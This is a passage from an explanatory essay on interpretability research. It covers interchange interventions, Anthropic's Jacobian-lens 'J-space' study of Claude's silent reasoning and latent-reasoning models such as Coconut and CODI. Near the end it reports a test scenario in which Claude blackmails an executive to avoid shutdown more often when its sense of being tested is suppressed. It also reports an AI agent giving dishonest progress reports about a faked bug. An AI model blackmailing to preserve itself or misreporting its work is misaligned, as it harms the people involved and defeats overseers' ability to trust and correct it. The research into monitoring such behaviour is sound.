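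The first check is the least conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove. The results also don't prove that Llama has no carry variable, since it might store one non-linearly. Successful swaps for the carry are therefore as ambiguous as failed ones.

### What makes a pass more convincing

Restricting the search to simple maps is the most common safeguard, and some evidence suggests that it works. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model did not start learning the task until around step 3,000. Rotations, which are simpler, approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) applies a similar restriction, replacing parts of a network with very simple functions, such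 as constants, and checking the smaller network with interchange interventions.

Researchers who use only simple maps will miss variables that a network stores in more complicated ways. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that even linear maps can create parasite features whenever a suitable pair of directions exists and the activations form tight enough clusters. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

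An untrained network is a useful control for powerful maps. If the same search succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained model isn't evidence of anything the model learned. The control requires a second search, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The control would probably miss parasite features, because these depend on directions that a model may acquire only through training.

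Testing on new inputs is easier, but researchers have to decide what should be new about them. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the problem showed up with new names but not with new texts. Even new vocabulary may not expose a problem. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues made the subject of a short review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. They tested the map on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, and the swap still made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other one, on average.

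Deliberately false claims, like the carry that adds 7, are a better check for this problem. If a method confirms those too, its confirmation of a plausible claim is weak evidence. But passing this check doesn't show that a particular explanation is right, and someone has to think of false claims about as complex as the one being tested.

The most direct way to evaluate a method is to test whether it finds the algorithm a network is already known to use and rejects the alternatives. Interchange intervention training produces such networks by training them both to solve the task and to give the algorithm's answers after swaps. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, one training step of this kind raised the tiny network's interchange accuracy from 81.25% to 100% without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. However, a network trained to follow a chosen algorithm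 may be much easier to interpret than one that learned from ordinary text. The training also relies on interchange interventions, so it can't provide a fully independent check on them.

Shared benchmarks such as MIB test different methods on the same models and tasks so that their results can be compared. Nobody knows the true algorithm of an ordinary language model, so the benchmark has to be based on a plausible hypothesis, such as MIB's carry variable for Llama. A ranking based on interchange accuracy alone would place the map that found a parasite feature above the rotations that found nothing. A benchmark could reduce this risk by also scoring methods on deliberately false claims and on whether removing the supposed variable damages the model's performance.

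## The word-like part of Claude's internal reasoning

A search that adjusts its map until the swaps work can end up confirming a false explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of search by calculating a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every token in its vocabulary before they tested any explanation. Each direction makes Claude more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They then found that Claude uses these directions for more than producing text. When it answers a question in several steps without writing them out, the intermediate results seem to pass through these same directions.

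If this holds generally, it counts against the strong reading, because the steps of Claude's reasoning would have labels that people can read. But the tool is built from a vocabulary, so it can find only what that vocabulary has words for.

### From a small change to a list of words

The tool is called the Jacobian lens. Suppose we add a vector δ to the activation at one layer and position. The remaining layers carry the change forward, which shifts the last-layer activations at that position and later ones. If δ is small enough, the shift is approximately Mδ, where M is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the last-layer activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

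M depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a little more "spider" in the middle layers mainly makes "eight" more likely. If it asks which animal spins webs, the same change makes "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged M over starting positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over 1,000 passages of text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

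J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three prompts, and the score of "eight" by 0, 0 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider", even in the third prompt, where the model is about to write "eight".

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding matrix W:

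lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, so the result is a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens uses the same formula without J(ℓ).

The difference matters most in the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In one example, Claude reached the answer "red" by way of "Mars", and the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, jumped to "red" at layer 38 and ranked it first from then on. None of the three lenses gives useful readings in roughly the first third of the network.

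The average covers some of what a model might say later better than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the effects that go into it are concentrated at short distances and at a few positions.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The lens gives each layer one vector per token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all points

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

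where the v's are any k of these word vectors, none of the a's is negative, and k is small, usually no more than 25.

Despite its name, the J-space isn't a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through activation space. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, and the word vectors typically span the whole space, so without the limits on k and on negative amounts, every possible activation would be in the J-space.

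In a plane with three word vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and with k equal to 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1), so it is not a subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its points. With a larger k, the J-space is made up of cones instead of rays.

There is therefore no fixed set of dimensions "outside the J-space". To split an activation, the researchers search for the combination of k word vectors that comes closest to it. They call this combination the J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The split depends on k, and the search is approximate.

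The J-space part is usually small, but the percentages that Gurnee and colleagues report measure different things:

| What they split | Word vectors allowed | Share of variance in the J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | The typical number active at that layer, about 25 | Never more than 10%, after subtracting what equally many random directions capture |
| Concept vectors (the activation just before Claude answers "Tell me about" a concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts) | 16 | 6–7% for the median concept |
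| Probes for an unspoken intermediate step | 25 | Usually 10–15% |

None of these figures is the share of Claude's reasoning that happens in words. Variance here measures size, and a small part of an activation can have a large effect. Variance is also a squared measure, so a component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of the vector's length.

### Report and deliberate control

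Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many specialised processes work separately and share selected information through a small common workspace. They tested the J-space for five properties of such a workspace: whether Claude can report its contents, control them on request, reason with them and reuse them for different purposes, and whether routine processing can run without them.

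To test whether Claude can report this part of its reasoning, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude wrote it, and when they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" one, Claude answered "Rugby". This result partly follows from how the lens is defined, since it measures effects on output.

A better test split each concept vector into its J-space part and its remainder and scaled both to the same size. Swaps along the J-space part put the new item among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The scaling favours the J-space part, which is naturally much smaller, so the comparison measures its effect per unit of size, not its normal contribution. But the remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so its small influence on the answer came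 through the J-space.

To test deliberate control, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". In a larger set of trials with similar calculations, the answer reached the lens's top five 95% of the time. The rate fell to 72% when Claude also had to keep an unrelated concept in mind.

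Some of this is priming. Just mentioning a concept or a sum in the prompt worked almost as well as asking Claude to concentrate on it, and telling Claude not to think about it made little difference. But calling it irrelevant to the task lowered the rate well below that for a mention alone, so instructions have some influence.

### Swapping a silent step

The most important experiments for the strong reading are about reasoning. In one, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

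The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If the two vectors are perpendicular and an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. If the vectors are not perpendicular, a short matrix calculation separates the two amounts first. After the swap, Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

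The test used 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is a demanding test because the swap has to produce one particular new answer.

Claude seems to use the intermediate step before it has the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step typically took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" vector contains some of "8" and the "ant" vector some of "6", so that swapping them changes the answer directly. If that were so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

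Arithmetic gives a longer chain of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 led to 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 led to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later steps evidently operated on whatever number they received.

But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and 21 appeared in the J-space already computed. So the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, perhaps with something like the helices and lookup features that other studies found. In this example, words label the results that pass from one step to the next, but the operation that produces a result can use another format.

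Gurnee and colleagues also tested steps they had located without the lens. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average for all the concepts and split the resulting probe into its J-space part and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space parts produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the word vectors. Swapping the remainders, which hold most of the variance, worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed.

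This is the study's best evidence that silent reasoning depends on word-linked directions. Claude represents much more about China than the lens can read, but on these questions the rest affects the answer mainly by changing the part the lens can read.

The words can be in a different language from the conversation. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). As with the multilingual research, English words in a lens don't show that the model reasons in English.

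### One vector, many questions

If the J-space makes information available for many purposes, the same swap should work for different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while Claude processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time.

The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, the predicted answer came first in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers.

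The swaps mostly failed where the original word was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. The number helix in other models makes the second explanation plausible. The lens did find 21 and 42 in the longer sum, so the problem doesn't affect every number.

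### What Claude does without the J-space

The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. The researchers gave Claude eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language in the J-space, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for the language, or for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed on essentially every trial. When they asked Claude to continue the Spanish text, it kept writing in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during both kinds of task before the swap, but continuing the text did not depend on it.

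The researchers also returned to line breaking, the task in which Haiku 3.5 represents the character count as a position on a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines correctly, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even when Claude had to give only the first letter of the count, and the swap changed "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages. Claude can evidently use a count without words and convert it into a word-linked form when a question requires it.

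Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position, across a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active word vectors. They left alone the vectors for Claude's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply stop Claude from saying its answer.

Under the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. At most positions in a collection of ordinary documents, Claude's predictions changed far less than on the two-step questions, and the text stayed fluent. Where predictions did change, they often became generic and no longer reflected things Claude had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name.

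Tests on 14 tasks showed a similar split. Claude could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, find answers in a passage and classify sentiment about as well as before. It fell well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because writing them down reduces its need to hold intermediate results in the J-space.

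Without its J-space, Claude did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall in which the model has to produce the answer itself. This complicates Anthropic's plain-language summary, which describes Claude without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" while still recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

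Difficult tasks may also be the first to fail under any kind of damage. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) partly controls for this. In a Qwen model, removing the ten word directions that best described each activation left 64% of answers correct, while removing ten directions for random words left 97% correct. The control is only partial because random words usually describe an activation poorly, so removing their directions changes it less. The language and line-width swaps are better evidence of selectivity, because the same change affected one use of the information but not another.

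### Training what Claude would say

If Claude's silent reasoning uses things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this using counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with relevant ethical principles. They did not train its behaviour on the tasks.

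After the training, Haiku behaved more honestly even in tests where nobody asked for a reflection. On cases where an AI agent had faked a software bug, an AI grader's dishonesty score for Haiku's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. A similar removal reversed only part of that improvement, so the training also changed something that the chosen words did not capture.

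### The view from neuroscience

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the research, including Dehaene and Naccache, cognitive neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired many of the experiments. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the J-space with the human workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the brain in how Claude reports, reuses and reasons with the contents of the J-space. They are particularly interested that these functions emerged from training, without anyone designing a workspace into the network. They also stress the differences. Brain activity can loop and sustain itself, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers once. The J-space also holds about 25 active word vectors, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working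 memory.

Further experiments narrowed the second difference. While Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any one position, and only one or two in any one layer. Many of the 25 vectors are probably related words that together represent one idea.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether information enters the J-space suddenly, as their theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries and gave Claude the blend in sentences such as one about a place someone had always wanted to visit. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, they were usually close to the activations for one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lens starts to give meaningful readings.

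The commentators exchanged ideas with Anthropic during the research, and some of their suggestions became experiments, so their commentary is less independent than an ordinary review. In the same collection, researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the moral status of AI systems, call the findings highly significant but are unsure about parts of the case for a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache think Claude has many of the functional ingredients of consciousness, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

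### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, but they can build the same lens for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, built one for Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior colleagues, using only 25 passages of text. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports reproducing several of the findings. He considers the swaps of intermediate steps strong evidence that models store such steps in consistent directions. But in some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the check that separated them in Claude was less clear there. He also warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results.

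*MicroLens* (2026) reproduced a two-step swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" in the model's internal representation at the word "Dallas", it answered "Sacramento". "Texas" was also readable with the lens at another position, but the same swap there did not change the answer. A word found with the lens therefore passes only the weakest of the four tests until someone intervenes on it.

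*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used a related lens on models that process images as well as text, and could also change answers that depend on an unstated step. Smaller efforts include *JLence*, which rebuilt the method for Qwen and Gemma models on a laptop, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can try the lens on open models. At least one informal attempt, on the old and much smaller GPT-2, failed.

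Using the lens as a detector is harder than reproducing selected examples. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for those words, Claude wrote that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

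This suggests that the directions matter, but it doesn't establish how well the lens detects such suspicions in general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the lens on a model trained as a test case for this problem. A score based on Anthropic's method had a median AUC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. A longer word list raised it to 0.717, so the choice of words to look for evidently makes a large difference.

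### What a vocabulary cannot show

The swaps show that when a question has steps that can be named, Claude often passes those steps along in directions linked to their names. The strong reading predicts that some reasoning depends on content nobody can describe, but these experiments found no example of this. The probe experiment is particularly relevant because content outside the J-space could have affected the answer separately, and very little of it did.

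As in the multilingual experiments, though, the researchers could test only steps that had names, because they needed to know what answer each swap should produce. The averaging can also make the lens miss the kind of case that the strong reading describes. For example, the direction that is active on certain recipes, court rulings and lines of Python might raise the score of "eggs" by 0.9 in the recipes, "appeal" by 0.9 in the rulings and "return" by 0.9 in the code. If each kind of text made up 1% of the passages, and the direction had no effect on these words elsewhere, the average effect on each word would be only 0.009. No word would stand out, even though the direction had a strong effect wherever it was active.

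The lens also misses many ordinary concepts, because it has vectors only for single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Nanda's team found that the Qwen lens sometimes returned Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases, so its lens can show ideas that an English vocabulary would split across several tokens.

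To get around this limit, Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens from Claude's average activations just before it would say each of about 12,700 common words, including long ones. When they used this lens to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" while Claude answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the nationality in the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the names was not enough. The second lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but researchers still have to choose the words in advance.

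Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would only list concepts without showing how they relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about how many legs a spider has or to a story about eight spiders with injured legs. At some positions the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is noise, concepts without single-token names or real content that people fail to recognise.

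Content outside the J-space can still be easy to describe. Most of the sparse autoencoder features the researchers examined were not closely aligned with any small set of word vectors. Typical examples tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop of code. An automated system wrote these descriptions, so they may contain errors. But the character count a model uses to decide where to break lines is a well-tested example.

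Viswanath found something similar in a small experiment described on an online forum. He injected only the part of a concept vector that lies outside the J-space and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model never named the concept, but a separate system that translates activations into English named it almost every time. So a model's inability to report something is weak evidence that people have no words for it.

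## Models trained to reason in vectors instead of written steps

In the cases so far, silent reasoning was a by-product of learning to predict text, but some researchers train models to do it on purpose. These latent reasoning models work through a problem in a series of vectors and put only the answer into words. They look like a good place to find reasoning that nobody can describe, because their intermediate steps don't have to make sense to a reader.

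Dilgren and Wiegreffe found more reassuring results for two widely used designs, Coconut and CODI. The models hardly needed their vectors for logic puzzles, but they did need them for arithmetic problems, where the researchers could often read ordinary solution steps from the vectors. How far this result extends depends on why the steps are readable, and one likely reason is the way these models learn.

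### How Coconut and CODI work

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the conversion into a token and feeds the last-layer activation straight back in as the next input. If Q is the question, the vectors are

z₁ = last-layer activation after reading Q,
z₂ = last-layer activation after reading Q and z₁,

and so on. After a fixed number of vectors, usually six in the experiments below, a special marker switches the model back to writing and it gives its answer.

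Each vector takes one forward pass and adds serial depth, as a written token does, but Coconut uses fewer passes in total. On school maths problems, it averaged about 9 tokens and vectors combined per problem, compared with 31 tokens for a similar model that wrote out its steps.

Nobody has examples of correct vectors to train on, so both designs start from written solutions. Coconut replaces the written steps in stages. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, give the quantity that training minimises at stage i as

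−log P(answer | Q, z₁, …, zᵢ, yᵢ₊₁, …, y_K),

where y₁ to y_K are the written steps. For a three-step problem, the model first works with one vector and the last two written steps, then with two vectors and the last step, and finally with three vectors and no written steps.

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, jointly trains a model to reason in written steps ("teacher" mode) and in vectors ("student" mode). Training rewards the student for giving the right answer and for matching the teacher's activations just before the answer begins. The penalty for a mismatch is |h(teacher) − h(student)|, averaged over the layers, where h is a layer's activations at that point. The vectors can therefore take any form, as long as they lead to roughly the same state as the written steps.

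### The claim that vectors search several paths at once

Suppose a puzzle uses made-up categories. All daxes are both wugs and zugs, all wugs are blickets, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that writes its steps has to choose between "wug" and "zug" before it knows which leads to the answer. A vector could represent both, and the next vector could represent everything that follows from either. This is a breadth-first search. Researchers have shown mathematically that Coconut could work this way, where the i-th vector is the average of the vectors for all the categories reachable in i steps.

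Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut searches this way. They designed ProsQA, a set of puzzles with many wrong paths, and Coconut did better on them than models that wrote out their steps. When they read Coconut's vectors with the logit lens, the probability was spread over several categories at first and over fewer later.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed the vectors. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion) on the logic datasets ProsQA and PrOntoQA and the maths problems of GSM8k-Aug. Then they inserted the end marker early, after zero to five vectors, and noted when the answer stopped changing.

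On the two logic datasets, Coconut nearly always gave its final answer with no vectors, and CODI needed at most 4% of its vectors on average. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps on the same puzzles.

If a model can give an answer without the vectors, a search in the vectors can't explain that answer. The model might search while it reads the prompt, or it might use a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a shortcut for PrOntoQA. At every fork, the right path leads to the category with the most onward links, so a model could solve the puzzles by counting how often each category appears. They also offer another explanation for the narrowing that Hao and colleagues saw. The leading category in the early vectors was already the model's final answer, so the model may just have become more confident in it.

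### The comparison with equal training

If the vectors did so little, it is unclear why Coconut did so well on ProsQA. The earlier comparisons used separate models, and the ones that answered directly had not been trained on the written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this difference with a design from Cywiński and colleagues (2025). They trained each model to answer directly, after written steps or after vectors, depending on a marker in the prompt. The three modes share weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the model does before it answers.

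These are the results for GPT-2 Small with Coconut:

| Dataset and training | Direct answer | Written steps | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, separate models | 76.0% | 74.2% | 98.0% |
| ProsQA, one model with three modes | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| GSM8k-Aug, separate models | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| GSM8k-Aug, one model with three modes | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% |

The vectors add nothing on ProsQA when the models being compared have had equal training. They seem to add 22 percentage points when separate models are compared, but that benefit apparently came from learning from the written solutions. CODI's vectors changed accuracy on the logic datasets by at most 0.4 points.

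CODI's vectors raised GPT-2's arithmetic score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 2.4. Cywiński and colleagues, however, had found a gain of 4.9 points in the same kind of Llama model. Both Llama results are far below the gain of 24.7 points that CODI's developers reported from separately trained models.

### Where parallel search does appear

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) confirmed the result on ProsQA. Its version of Coconut, also based on GPT-2, was right 99.0% of the time with its vectors and 96.6% without them. The final answer ranked first among the categories from the start, whereas in a model that wrote its steps, the correct next category ranked first until the last step, as it should if the model was working through the puzzle.

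The result was different for small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. A two-layer model was right 94.5% of the time with its vectors and 13.8% without them. Its vectors gave the most weight to the correct next category and some to the alternatives, much as the search theory predicts. But a twelve-layer model was right 61.6% of the time with its vectors and 63.0% without them, which suggests that larger models find shortcuts that small ones can't.

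Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that needs no extra training. It feeds a blend of token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, back into the model instead of a single chosen token. In QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, activations after the blend were almost identical to those after the single most likely token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Most blends consisted almost entirely of one token. The others often mixed punctuation marks or prepositions, which has little to do with exploring several solutions.

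A control experiment further weakens the evidence from readable patterns. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the same stages as Coconut but gave it fixed, learned inputs in place of its own activations. The model solved 95.4% of the ProsQA puzzles, and its activations showed the same narrowing towards the right answer even though it had no feedback loop, so this pattern is not evidence that a feedback loop performs a search. The best evidence for parallel search is that accuracy dropped when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the vectors from their smallest models. That result shows only that those models need the vectors, and leaves open what they use them for.

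### Reading the steps of a maths problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpreted the vectors only on GSM8k-Aug, where stopping early did change the answers. They used the logit lens, which is better justified here than in the middle layers because each vector is the kind of last-layer activation that a model normally turns into a token.

In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution in the dataset has three steps:

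10 × 3 = 30
5 × 8 = 40
30 + 40 = 70

In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the lens ranks 3 and 10 near the top for the first vector and 30 first for the second. It ranks 5 and 8 near the top for the fourth vector and 40 first for the fifth. At the last position it ranks 70 first, and the model answers 70.

The researchers wrote a program to look for such traces in more than a thousand problems by working backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it looks for 30 and 40 among the lens's top ten tokens at positions before the 70, then for 5 and 8 before the 40, and for 10 and 3 before the 30. The program counts a trace as found only if every part appears in a possible order.

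Across the four models, the program found a correct trace in 65 to 93% of the problems each model answered correctly. As a check, the researchers also had the program look for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time, so the lists of ten tokens aren't so broad that almost any trace would fit.

However, the 65–93% range depends on a generous rule that let the program treat any number in the question as available, even if the lens never showed it. Without this rule, the score for the GPT-2 version of Coconut fell from 93% to 65%, and the scores for the other three models fell from 65–71% to 8–17%. In those three models, the lens mostly shows results such as 30 and 40, not the numbers that produced them. It rarely shows plus or multiplication signs in any model, so the operations must be inferred from the numbers.

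The random traces are also an easy comparison, because a trace from another problem usually has different numbers and a different answer. Wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question would be a harder test. When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct trace 24 to 36% of the time, although in these cases the lens showed a wrong trace more strongly.

Some searches fail because of limits in the search method. In one problem, the task is to find how many crabs three people have altogether. The dataset's solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The lens shows 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, so the model probably added the three numbers in one step. That method is just as easy to understand, but it wasn't on the list of accepted solutions. The lens also can't show a number that takes several tokens, and it can't distinguish 30% from 30.

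Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, it fell from 85% to 20%.

### Checking a trace without knowing the solution

Searching for known solutions would not help much with monitoring, because in the interesting cases nobody knows what the model is doing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining. It takes the top number in each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it from the available numbers, and tests those calculations by changing the question.

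Suppose we propose that the vector that decodes to 30 in Carmen's problem holds the result of 10 × 3. If we change the three crosswords to six, that vector should decode to 60. If it still decodes to 30, the proposed step is wrong or the model has reorganised its solution. The vector that decodes to 40 should still do so, because the number of sudokus hasn't changed.

The researchers work through another problem in full. Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals ever given out. In the Llama version of CODI, the third vector reads 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 23 doesn't separate the two, because both calculations then give 18, and so does the vector. Changing 5 to 6 does separate them, because the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. The vector reads 16. Changing 10 to 20 would make the second calculation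 give 7, but the vector still reads 17. The program therefore accepts 22 − 5 and goes on to find 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, the right answer.

The program tests each proposed step with three changes to the question. For Coconut on GPT-2, it could assemble a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one test, 84% when every step had to pass at least two, and 67% when every step had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the medal example shows that a false step can pass one test. Complete traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers, so a missing trace could be a warning that an answer is unreliable.

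The medal example also shows that an assembled trace may not match the order in which the model worked. The number 39 appeared in the second vector, before 17 appeared in the third, and the program found no calculation that could explain the 39. The model may have worked out 17 while reading the question, or it may have reached 39 by another route.

The method also requires every number to be different and to be a single token, and only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met this requirement. There must also be few enough possible operations to try them all. The method would not work well on logic puzzles where every step is either true or false, because a changed result could then have many causes.

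### Whether the answers depend on the decoded steps

Changing the question tests whether a vector follows a particular calculation, but not whether the answer depends on that vector. The new number of crosswords could affect the answer by another route, even if the vector also changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe explicitly do not claim that the model uses the traces they decode.

They do have evidence that the vectors matter as a whole. When they replaced each vector with its average over many maths problems, which removes anything specific to the current one, accuracy on arithmetic fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 points. The drop on arithmetic is compatible with the equal-training comparison, where Coconut's vectors added almost nothing in either base model. A model that has only learned to answer after vectors can depend on them heavily, even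 if a model that has also learned to answer directly does just as well without them.

Cywiński and colleagues come closest to showing that a model uses the decoded numbers to reach its answer. In a CODI model solving three-step problems, they found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors. They used activation patching to confirm that the answer depended on those results. The patching result is better evidence than a readable trace, but it comes from one small model and one type of problem.

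In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found a similar dependence in short problems and found where it no longer holds. They trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply a running total by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The second gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16.

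On this two-step version, the lens recovered the intermediate total from all six vectors. But when Liang and Pan corrupted one of the inputs and tried to repair the result by patching, it worked only at the marker before the vectors and at the first two vectors. Patching the later vectors had no effect, although they contained the right number. The later vectors therefore pass the weakest of the four tests but fail the test of use, a failure the lens alone would not reveal.

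With three steps, the model still formed both intermediate totals, but with four or more, only the last one or two were readable. When Liang and Pan used a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last total disappeared from the vectors.

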